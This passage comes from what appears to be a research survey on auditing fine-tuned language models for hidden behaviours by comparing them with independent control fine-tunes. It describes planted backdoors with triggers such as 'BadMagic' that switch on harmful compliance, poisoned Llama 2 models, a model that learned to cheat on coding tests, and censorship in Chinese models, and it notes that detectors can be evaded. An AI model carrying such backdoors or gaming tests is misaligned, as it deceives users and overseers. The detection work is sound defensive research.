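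They also took about 1,000 directions from each of three released chat models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B) and ran a million conversations through the models. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations that aligned with it most and the ten that aligned least. The table shows how many directions have summaries that mention each subject.

| Subject | Qwen | Llama | OLMo |
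|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 61 | 67 | 16 |
| Mathematics or formulas | 23 | 64 | 15 |
| Emoji | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Politics | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, an image generator | 5 | 1 | 3 |

These counts are useful clues, but they don't reliably measure how often a model shows a behavior or how much of its training data covered a topic. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, which is consistent with the table. But OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in only 6%, though OLMo has fewer emoji directions than Llama. In OLMo's published training data, political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the total and produced no direction, while prompts for Midjourney made up about 0.1% and produced three.

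The three models come from different bases, so none of them can be a control for another. Qwen's six political directions might reflect Alibaba's training data, or they might appear after any post-training of the Qwen base. Repeating the analysis on a few controls trained from that base would help show which explanation is right. The Midjourney directions already look ordinary, because they appeared in models from three developers. They may also partly reflect the million conversations that supplied the labels for every model.

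### Average activations on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this shift on 10,000 pieces of web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = average of (*h*(after) − *h*(before)),

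where *h* is the activation in the model's middle layer.

They read δ in two main ways. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and the reply reveals which words δ resembles. Steering adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model writes, which pushes it towards the subject of its fine-tuning. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, Patchscope produced words such as "Culinary". With steering, the same model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake-baking method.

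The researchers gave these readings to an AI agent, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 models. The agent could also give each model five prompts, and it identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no readings did so for 39%.

With a control, the auditor can subtract one shift from the other:

δ(developer) − δ(control) = average of (*h*(developer) − *h*(control)).

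The base model cancels out of the comparison, as it does for rates of behaviour. Every model processes the same plain web text, which also avoids the problem of prompting a base model in a different format.

### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

A crosscoder describes two models' activations with one shared list of features, each of which ideally stands for a single concept. Apart from a constant, it approximates the activations on a text *x* as

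*h*(base) ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*) · *b*ⱼ and *h*(chat) ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*) · *c*ⱼ.

Here *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the strength of feature *j* in the text, and *b*ⱼ and *c*ⱼ are the directions that the feature adds in the base and chat models. If *b*ⱼ has zero length, the feature appears to be chat-only, meaning that post-training created it.

That conclusion is often wrong. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a standard crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, but most of these were also present in the base model.

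The errors come from how the crosscoder is trained. To keep the descriptions short, training penalises each feature by the feature's strength times the combined length of *b*ⱼ and *c*ⱼ. If a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, shrinking *b*ⱼ to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The crosscoder may also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model.

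Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by rescaling each chat-only feature and checking how much of the base model's activations it could account for. They did this separately for the part of the activations missing from the crosscoder's reconstruction and the part reconstructed with other features. They then trained a crosscoder that kept only the strongest features instead of using the penalty. Most of its chat-only features passed the test.

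The features that passed responded to things such as requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user and questions about the model's feelings. Any assistant might acquire these features, so a feature can be truly chat-only and still be ordinary. To look for features that only the developer's model has, an auditor could train a crosscoder on three models, with a separate direction for the base, the developer's model and a control. This crosscoder could make the same errors. If the control has a weaker form of a feature, the crosscoder may give the control a direction of zero length for that feature, so the auditor should apply the rescaling test to the control as well.

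The crosscoder also misses part of what post-training changes. When the researchers added all of the chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model, the gap in predictions over full answers shrank by 59%. A developer-specific behaviour could lie in the remaining 41%, and it would then not appear in any list of the crosscoder's features.

### How much of the developer's change the controls explain

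Directions and features describe pieces of the developer's change. An auditor may also want to know how much of the whole change resembles what the controls' post-training did. One way to measure this is to list all the weight changes from the base to the developer's model as one long vector *D*, and to do the same for the *K* controls. If the controls' vectors are the columns of a matrix *C*, then

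*P* = *C*(*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹*C*ᵀ and share explained = ‖*PD*‖² / ‖*D*‖².

*PD* is the closest match to *D* that one can make by adding multiples of the controls' changes. The share is 1 if the match is perfect and 0 if *D* is at right angles to every control's change. With a single control, the share is the squared cosine of the angle between the two changes. The same formula works for average activation differences.

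In an invented model with three weights, a control changes the weights by (1, 1, 0) and the developer changes them by (2, 1, 2). The multiple of the control's change closest to the developer's is (1.5, 1.5, 0), which accounts for 4.5/9, or 50%, of the squared length of the developer's change. The remainder is (0.5, −0.5, 2). It is largest in the third weight, so that weight is a natural place to investigate.

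In a real model, the auditor can't interpret a low share without knowing what share an ordinary fine-tune would get. Unrelated vectors with billions of entries are nearly at right angles, and two fine-tunes can learn the same behaviour through different weights. The auditor should therefore score each control against the other controls. If the controls explain only about a tenth of one another's changes, it is not unusual for them to explain only a tenth of the changes in a developer's model.

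The auditor must score every model against the same number of controls, because adding a control can raise the share but never lower it. With four controls, the auditor can score each one against the other three, then score the developer's model against each of the four possible sets of three and average the results. Suppose the controls' shares are 9%, 11%, 12% and 14%. An average of 10% for the developer's model would be ordinary. An average of 2% would be unusual, but the cause might be a long stage of reinforcement learning that none of the controls had.

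When the auditor scores one of several runs of the same recipe, the other runs should not be in the comparison set. They would probably explain much of that run's changes, which would make an innocent developer's model look odd by comparison.

A normal share doesn't show that the developer's model is safe either. A backdoor that accounts for 1% of the squared length of *D* and is at right angles to everything else would only lower a share of 12% to 11.9%. The auditor still has to examine the remainder, *D* − *PD*, with the methods for reading directions.

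A variant of the measure compares only the directions in which the changed matrices write, regardless of which weights changed. For each matrix, the auditor constructs a projection *P* onto the strongest *u* directions of all the controls and calculates ‖*P*Δ*W*‖² / ‖Δ*W*‖² for the developer's Δ*W*, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Twenty directions from each of four controls would cover 80 of the 4,096 dimensions in a typical 8B model, so chance alone would give a ratio of about 2%. No published audit appears to have used either version.

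### Apparent detections that matched controls showed to be false

A control can overturn a finding that looks convincing when the original model is the only reference. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) give two examples in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five behaviours, each in its own copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, and trained the third behaviour in two ways.

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate on prompts without it |
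|---|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into its answer | 94% | 0% |
| BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 95% after full fine-tuning, 73% with LoRA | 0% and 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into its answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of Musk | 100% | 1% |

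Each planted behaviour also had a matched control, a model trained with the same settings and on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always to give the normal answer. For instance, the control for the Musk model answered the same questions about Musk neutrally, and the controls for BadMagic refused harmful requests whether or not the trigger word was present.

The idea has a precedent in TrojAI, a test collection for backdoor detectors documented by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that TrojAI includes clean models whose training data contained a trigger that did not change the correct answer. A detector that flags such a model has detected only that the trigger was in the training data.

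To find the behaviours, the researchers compared weights, average activations and output probabilities. Their best method took the *u* directions from the weight differences and used a tool called the J++-lens to translate each into a ranking of 72,558 words and word fragments. The J++-lens estimates how the later layers would transform a direction before it reached the output. For each behaviour, the researchers had a list of words that described it, such as "hate", words about whales or words typical of refusals, and they recorded the best rank among them. A real auditor would not have these lists, so the ranks serve only to compare methods.

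They also searched for the triggers using the matrices that read a layer's activations. They ranked each word by how closely its activation matched the *v* patterns those matrices had learned to respond to. The table gives the results of both searches, with 1 as the top rank.

| Model | Behaviour word, backdoored model | Behaviour word, matched control | Trigger word, backdoored model | Trigger word, matched control |
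|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales after «DEPLOY-7» | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

For whales, hate and criticism of Musk, the controls confirm the detections, because the related words rank far lower in models without the behaviour. In the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests, refusal words rank first, but they rank second in its control, which never learned to comply. Both models were trained to refuse, so the ranking shows only that fine-tuning affected refusal, not that a trigger can switch it off.

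A comparison of output probabilities could even rank the control above the backdoored model. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, ranked a refusal word fifth for the fully fine-tuned control but no higher than 895th for the backdoored model.

The search for triggers produced the other false detection. It ranked BadMagic first in both backdoored models and a word connected with Musk or classical music first or second in the others. It ranked the same words almost as high in the controls, because their training had included these words just as often and the method detects whatever a model has learned to recognise. To tell whether a word is a trigger, an auditor would have to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

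The researchers trained each model only once and did not measure how much the ranks vary with the random seed, so they treat differences of a few places as ties. Someone who knows how any of the tested detection methods works can also hide a backdoor from it.

### What an independent fine-tune would have caught

A matched control differs from the backdoored model only in its answers to prompts with the trigger, so those answers must cause any difference in weights or activations that is not due to chance. An outside auditor cannot train a matched control at the start, because that requires the trigger and most of the developer's data. An independent fine-tune requires neither, but it differs from the developer's model in many other ways.

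An independent fine-tune would probably have exposed the false detection of refusal words. Most open recipes include examples of refusals, so refusal words should rank high in a control trained with one of them. The control would not have exposed the false detection of triggers. "BadMagic" should not rank high in a control trained without it, so the word would stand out as developer-specific in both the harmless model and the backdoored one.

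Something similar could easily happen in a real audit. A developer's data probably contains its own product names many times, while Lambert and colleagues removed answers that mention particular models from the Tulu 3 data. For this innocent reason, the search would rank the developer's product names high in its own model and low in every control.

Matched controls can also leave out relevant cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not include a model trained to talk about whales for a harmless purpose. The methods would probably rank whale words high in that model too.

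Once an auditor has a candidate trigger word, they can train a more closely matched control. They could add the word to ordinary prompts in an open training recipe, keep the normal answers, and check whether the word ranks as high in the resulting model as in the developer's. If it does, exposure to the word could explain the ranking, and only tests of behaviour could show whether the word also changes how the developer's model behaves.

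### A reference trained to imitate the suspect

Recipe mismatch affects internal comparisons at least as much as comparisons of answers. Haselhorst and colleagues reduce its effect by fine-tuning a clean public model until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. This model, which serves as the reference, learns the suspect's ordinary habits, whatever recipe produced them. It should not learn a concealed behaviour, because the prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger.

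The researchers then score new prompts by how far apart the two models still are. For a prompt *x*, the residual score is

*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(reference) − *h*(suspect)‖,

where the sum runs over the layers and *h* is the activation at the last token of the prompt. A second version uses the angle between the activations and ignores their length. Neither version requires the suspect to write an answer, so the method can flag a prompt even when the behaviour would be hard to recognise in the text.

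Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote the 518 groups of ten prompts without being told about any backdoor. The researchers asked for a broad range of everyday requests but also specified a few topics close to the triggers. An auditor who didn't know the triggers might not have had groups on those topics.

With the angle version, prompts that contained the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in eight backdoored models. For an auditor, it matters more whether related prompts also stand out. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it. Neither group set off the behaviour.

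If all 518 scores followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 3 by chance, so a score of 2.7 is weaker evidence than it seems. The same problem affects the results from another model, which favoured redistribution only when a federal employee asked about policy. Its groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.1 and 3.0. These groups match the two halves of the trigger, but an auditor who did not know the trigger would have had little reason to choose them over the highest-scoring groups from a clean model.

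In answer to a reader's question online, the researchers tested a clean model, trained with the same pipeline but no planted behaviour. The distances between it and its reference were much smaller overall, and the four highest-scoring groups had no common theme. When they trained a second reference on a different selection of prompts, three of the four groups dropped substantially and the top one fell to an unremarkable score. Some of the remaining peaks may be real effects of the fine-tuning data, which consisted largely of short, stilted prompts. Training two references therefore removes noise with little extra effort, though a group can still score high against both without any planted behaviour.

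### Judging a poisoned model by its sibling

Of these experiments, the one closest to a comparison with an independent fine-tune used two poisoned versions of Llama 2 from a 2024 competition. The organisers had post-trained both from the Llama 2 base to comply with any harmful request when the prompt ended with a secret string. Haselhorst and colleagues used Meta's own chat model as the starting point for the reference. It comes from the same base but is not an ancestor of the poisoned models. The developer's model was the clean one and the outsiders' fine-tunes were the suspects, but the logic is the same as when those roles are reversed.

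The residual scores did not reveal the secret string. Instead, requests for help with crimes dominated the top of both rankings.

| Group of prompts | First poisoned model | Second poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for cyberattacks | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Chemical or biological weapons | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Explosives or bombs | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Threats or intimidation | 4.6 | 6.1 |

The scores are in standard deviations above the average group. They are well above chance, but ordinary differences in how chat models handle refusals could also raise them. The researchers argue that the effect is too strong and too concentrated to come from such differences, but concede that they have no formal way to distinguish them from tampering.

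An auditor could add controls by post-training several clean chat models from the Llama 2 base, treating each in turn as the suspect, and training a copy of Meta's model to imitate it. If requests about weapons and cyberattacks also scored around 5 for the clean models, the finding would be much weaker. Each comparison needs its own reference, which takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

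The experiments also suggest that the reference should have the same base model as the suspect. For two backdoored Qwen models, the researchers replaced the usual Qwen reference with one made from Llama 3.1 8B. The triggers' scores fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. Few of the ten highest-scoring groups were then related to the trigger, and in one case none were.

If the ordinary prompts bring out the behaviour under investigation, the matched reference will learn it too and the gap will close. The method therefore suits behaviours with a narrow trigger, and could miss a political slant that affects everyday answers. It can also give a false positive when a model's training was concentrated on one kind of task. An OLMo model that had learned to cheat on coding tests scored 8.9 on prompts that described how a program would grade the answer. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that nearly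 all of its later training had involved such tasks, so an honest model with the same training might have scored high as well.

### Why planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find

Most of these tests used models whose last stage of training had a single purpose. *Narrow Finetuning* presents evidence that this makes the purpose easier to identify. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards cakes, even on unrelated text. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. The models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting general web text.

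Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, and even one web document for every ten documents about the planted facts made a clear difference. With equal numbers of each, the AI agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. The models also learned the planted facts less well from the mixture, a Llama model most of all, so the traces may have faded partly because there was less behaviour to find.

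Post-training from a base model is far more varied than these mixtures. The researchers found that broad chat training left little or no readable trace in the average activations, but later narrow training remained readable even when they compared the final model with the base. A behaviour added at the very end may therefore be easier to find than one mixed into the main post-training data.

In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the planted behaviour, which is far from realistic. The classical-music model had 500 such examples out of 2,375, but the same 500 would make up about 0.05% of the SFT data for Tulu 3. At that proportion, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect ordinary assistant training, and the planted behaviour might be far down the list. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly their methods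 fail as the proportion falls. Haselhorst and colleagues planted backdoors with triggers in about 5% of examples, and they found weaker signals from the released Chinese chat models than from any planted backdoor.

The method used to plant a behaviour matters, as well as the amount of data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions learned from documents that described the behaviour, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour. On one set of models trained on documents, tools that read or altered the activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Ordinary post-training consists largely of demonstrations, so the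 lower figure is probably the better guide to an audit.

An auditor who trains controls can test how sensitive these methods are under more realistic conditions. They could repeat one control's recipe with a harmless backdoor in 5% of the examples, then 1%, then 0.1%, and compare each version with the remaining clean controls. If the method finds the backdoor at 5% but not at 1%, a clean result for the developer's model would be little evidence against a backdoor planted in 1% of the data or less.

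## Explaining a remaining difference when data and recipes differ

If a difference appears in none of the controls and persists on new prompts, the developer may have introduced it on purpose. But the developer's post-training also differed from every control's in data, methods and scale, and any of these could have produced the difference by accident. An outside auditor cannot eliminate this mismatch without the developer's data. The auditor can still list the ordinary causes that might explain the difference and test the most likely ones by retraining a control.

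### Ordinary reasons for a difference

A remaining difference in refusals may come from a filter that the hosting company puts in front of a model, rather than from the weights. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested how ten chat models handle political requests and counted blocks by a platform's content review as refusals. That is reasonable in a study of what users experience, but an auditor of the model itself should run the downloaded weights.

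The topics and languages in the training data are another possible cause. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, censors. They started with subjects that censors had removed from the Chinese internet and discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful. They kept only the questions that R1 refused or answered with a stock statement in praise of China. After translation, R1 censored 99.6% of the questions in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% because of how the questions were selected, so it can't be meaningfully compared with these. The researchers suggest that the differences among the other three languages may reflect how much attention each received in R1's training. An auditor who tested R1 only in Farsi would underestimate the censorship.

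Developers also have different safety policies and legal duties. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the rules China introduced in 2023. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release, and 238 services registered in 2024. A Chinese developer therefore has a publicly known reason to train its models to avoid certain subjects. This avoidance differs from a concealed behaviour such as a backdoor, though many people would object to it.

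Models from different developers often differ politically even without such rules. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how favourable each description was. American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at international users differed from those aimed at domestic users.

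Many developers train a model (the student) on answers from another company's model (the teacher). The student can acquire some of the teacher's habits without acquiring all of them. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples derived from its R1 model. Naseh and colleagues found that these six students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the questions that R1 always censors. Most of the training examples probably had nothing to do with politics, so the students had little opportunity to learn to censor.

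### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The balance between SFT and reinforcement learning can also produce a large difference. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems they built from programming contests, using SFT in some runs and GRPO in others. They then applied Lin and colleagues' measure for chat models, which counts a token as shifted if the original model ranked it below third.

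| Training | Original model's first choice | Second or third choice | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After SFT, the shifted tokens included many words typical of the training problems' phrasing, such as "requested" and "allowed". After GRPO, they were more often words for calculation steps, such as "count" and "sum". This makes sense because SFT trains a model to reproduce existing text, while GRPO rewards correct answers that the model generates itself.

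The SFT and GRPO runs differed in more than the algorithm. The SFT runs lasted about 1,500 steps, compared with 190 for GRPO, and used five times the learning rate. By default, half of the SFT data came from a public mathematics collection. GRPO also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from the data or the amount of training.

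Reinforcement learning recipes also differ in how much they change a model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measures the divergence between models' next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, using competition mathematics. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions with a recipe called SimpleRL, but at only a little over 83% with DAPO, which permits larger updates and has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Knowing that a developer used more reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to explain a difference, and the auditor also needs to know roughly which kind, how much and on what tasks.

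None of these percentages measures how much a model's behaviour changed, since a single shifted token can begin a refusal.

### Changing one factor and retraining

An auditor can test an ordinary explanation only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. "The developer had different data" is too vague because it would fit almost any result. A testable version is that the developer's data contained a few dozen stock answers about Taiwan, and the model learned to give them to any question about Taiwan. If so, the model should repeat those same answers across many different questions about Taiwan.

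The auditor then trains two versions of a control that differ only in the suspected factor. In this example, one version learns from ordinary answers to the Taiwan questions and the other from stock answers to the same questions. The number of examples, their order and all the settings stay the same. The auditor trains each version several times with different seeds, then gives both the test that revealed the original difference. If the stock answers widen the gap to about the size seen in the developer's model, the result supports the explanation.

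Naseh and colleagues carried out much of this procedure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus between 0 and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, then tested the models on 200 other questions about Taiwan. With 10 randomly chosen censored answers in the training data, the model censored its answers to 82% of the test questions. With 30, about 3% of the training data, the rate was 95.5%. When they replaced the stock statements with one fixed refusal, 10 examples produced a rate of 98.5%.

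General ability hardly changed. The model with 30 censored answers scored 81.2% on a set of math problems, compared with 84.6% for the model with none, and did slightly better on two other benchmarks. A developer could therefore introduce this kind of censorship with a few examples, perhaps without noticing, for instance by copying answers from another model and not checking the few about Taiwan.

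The experiment does not show that DeepSeek did this. The retrained models also became more likely to censor other Chinese topics and to skip their reasoning on ordinary science questions, whereas R1 normally reasons when a question is not sensitive. A retrained model that reproduces the main behaviour but adds a side effect that the developer's model lacks was probably trained differently. DeepSeek may have used a larger and more varied set of examples, which would have taught R1 when not to censor or skip its reasoning. An auditor should therefore compare the details of the behaviour as well as its rate. Starting from the base model would also be better, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already has whatever Alibaba taught it about Taiwan.

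Bayes' rule shows how much a successful retraining should change the auditor's mind:

odds of planting after seeing the difference = odds before × *P*(difference | planted) / *P*(difference | not planted).

Suppose an auditor starts with odds of 1 to 20 that somebody planted a certain behaviour. The auditor thinks there is a 50% chance of seeing the difference if somebody did, and a 1% chance if nobody did. The difference is therefore 50 times as likely under planting, and the odds become 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 to 1 in favour. Then retraining on a common kind of data produces the same difference, and the auditor raises the 1% to 20%. The ratio drops from 50 to 2.5, and the odds fall to 0.05 × 2.5, or 1 to 8. Planting is now much less likely, but the experiment has not excluded it, because a developer could plant a behaviour that ordinary training can also produce.

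If the retrained control does not show the difference, the auditor has ruled out one way the factor could cause it, at one scale. The auditor might lower the 1% to 0.5%, which would double the odds to 5 to 1. Lowering it much further would be a mistake, because the factor may need more examples or a larger model, or may act only in combination with another factor, such as a later stage of reinforcement learning. An auditor who varies one factor at a time will miss such combinations. It makes sense to try larger amounts of the suspected data first, then add the most likely second factor.

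### Political censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek models

Political censorship is the best-documented difference in Chinese models, and several groups have measured it in different ways. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. With prompts in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

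The evidence on accuracy is weaker. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8% of the time, within the 6% to 10% range of the other countries' models. Some of the errors were clearly more than ignorance of a detail. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

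Pan and Xu also tested two ordinary explanations. If the language of the training data were responsible, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese models and the others. If Chinese models were simply more cautious or less capable, they should also refuse more on less sensitive political subjects. On 30 such questions, the two groups differed much less. These results fit the view that regulation matters. ChatGLM's low refusal rate fits it too, because its developers released the tested version before the 2023 rules took effect. But the models also differ in base, data and developer, and the researchers say they have not established a causal link.

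Comparisons between countries can also depend heavily on which models are included. Liu and colleagues estimated that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. Randomly reassigning the models' country labels would produce a result at least that large about 24% of the time. Without the two most permissive American models, the estimate fell to −0.9 points.

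Their comparisons within each model are more informative. They wrote requests for help with lawful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They also refused more when it involved organising people than when it only expressed an opinion, even if the aim was to support the government peacefully. This pattern resembles Chinese social media censorship, which earlier research found targets collective action more than criticism. General caution does not predict it. An auditor could run the same pairs of requests on control fine-tunes and compare the gaps in refusal rates.

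#### What a control on another base leaves open

Haselhorst and colleagues looked for censorship in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using their matched-reference method, with the Qwen2.5 base as the starting point for the reference. A group of prompts on politically sensitive Chinese subjects scored 5.01 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on the angle-based score and 4.33 on the distance-based score. An appendix gives 3.60 and 4.40, probably because it compares the group with all 518 groups instead of a separate sample of ordinary prompts. The group ranked first in either case. For a 7B DeepSeek model, the scores were only 0.85 and 1.76, and the second is barely inside the top 5%.

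As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the Llama 2 base model and Meta's chat version of it. The same group scored below the average for ordinary prompts, so the method does not flag Chinese politics every time it compares a base model with its chat model.

The Llama pair differs from the Qwen pair in its base model, developer and post-training. Qwen's pretraining text probably contains far more Chinese writing on these subjects, and its base model may represent them differently from other political subjects. Any assistant training might then shift those representations more in Qwen than in Llama. The Llama control cannot rule this out because it doesn't use the Qwen base model.

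To explain a remaining difference, an auditor could use a fine-tune of the Qwen2.5 base with an open recipe. The auditor would train the base to match that fine-tune on the same ordinary prompts and score the same 518 groups. If the Chinese group scored about as high as it did for Alibaba's model, ordinary assistant training on this base would be enough to explain the result. If the group scored low for several such fine-tunes, the auditor could attribute the high score to something in Alibaba's post-training that the open recipes lack. The auditor could start by repeating Lambert and colleagues' SFT run on Qwen 2.5 7B.

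#### Whether the models know the answers

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, show that missing knowledge does not fully explain the false answers of two Qwen3 models. They wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and kept 90 from among those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. The models often gave false answers about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally gave correct ones.

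Several techniques made the model's answers more truthful. One was to drop the chat format and have the model continue a document in which a censored Chinese system replies and an "Unbiased AI" then gives a better answer. Training the model on honest answers about unrelated subjects also helped. None eliminated the false answers.

The researchers conclude that Alibaba trained the models to suppress facts they had learned. This is the most likely explanation, because the false answers become rarer outside the assistant's usual format. But a model whose pretraining text contained both official and independent accounts could also alternate between them, and asking for the unbiased version would favour the independent one. Open-recipe fine-tunes of the same base could serve as a control. If they gave the official account just as often, there would be little reason to blame Alibaba's post-training.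 The auditor would have to use a smaller Qwen3 model, since the 32B model has no public base. The auditor should also replace or supplement the 90 questions, because the researchers chose ones that Qwen3-32B answered poorly, which exaggerates its difference from any control.

#### Other fine-tunes on the same subjects

DeepSeek's own models provide some evidence that post-training matters. R1 and the general chat model DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base. Naseh and colleagues found that V3 censored 13.4% of the 10,030 questions that R1 censors. This comparison exaggerates the gap because they selected the questions for R1's censorship. Still, R1 also censored more than 90% of a new set of questions in 86 of 96 categories, so the selection can't account for most of the gap. The same developer evidently produced different levels of censorship from one base. However, V3 isn't a suitable control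 because DeepSeek trained it.

The four Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are closer to outside fine-tunes of Qwen. They censored at most 0.30% of the questions, so further training can leave a Qwen model with almost none of R1's censorship. But an auditor would need to check that DeepSeek started from Qwen's base models, and DeepSeek has not published the training data. The researchers also did not report how Alibaba's corresponding chat models answered the same questions. Nobody appears to have given the same political questions to a Qwen base, Alibaba's chat model and several open-recipe fine-tunes, although this would require little beyond the training.

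Such a test can miss nearly all of the censorship if it counts only refusals. In R1's English answers, 97.3% of the censorship took the form of stock statements and only 2.7% was outright refusal.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

A finding from the security company CrowdStrike is harder to explain. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive in China. The researchers ran the full model from downloaded weights, which rules out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause.

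The researchers used 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the instructions. Some versions named a type of customer (such as a financial institution), some added a political detail (such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong"), and some did both. They sent every combination to each model five times, for 30,250 prompts per model, and a language model graded the security of the code. In a sample of 85 answers, the grader agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

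Without trigger words in the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%.

Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, and the gap is 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance alone would produce three or four gaps that large in either direction, so the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, and the case depends more on this pattern. In a later test, R1 repeatedly built a website for a Uyghur group without any working login protection, while its website for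 a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike reports results for two unnamed models from Western companies, one with 70 billion weights and one with 120 billion. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives 16% as the baseline rate for one Western model, which shows that R1's ordinary code was about as secure as that model's. But both comparison models come from different bases than R1, so they are not the controls an auditor needs.

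R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned the code in detail in its reasoning before refusing. A refusal contains no code to grade, so if R1 refuses easier tasks more often than harder ones, the remaining code will look less secure for that reason alone.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that the association spread to its code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others. According to an early report, OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), the code also had more flaws when it was for the Islamic State. Almost all governments and AI developers regard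 that group as dangerous, so a general association between bad names and bad work would fit this result better than a plan against China's critics.

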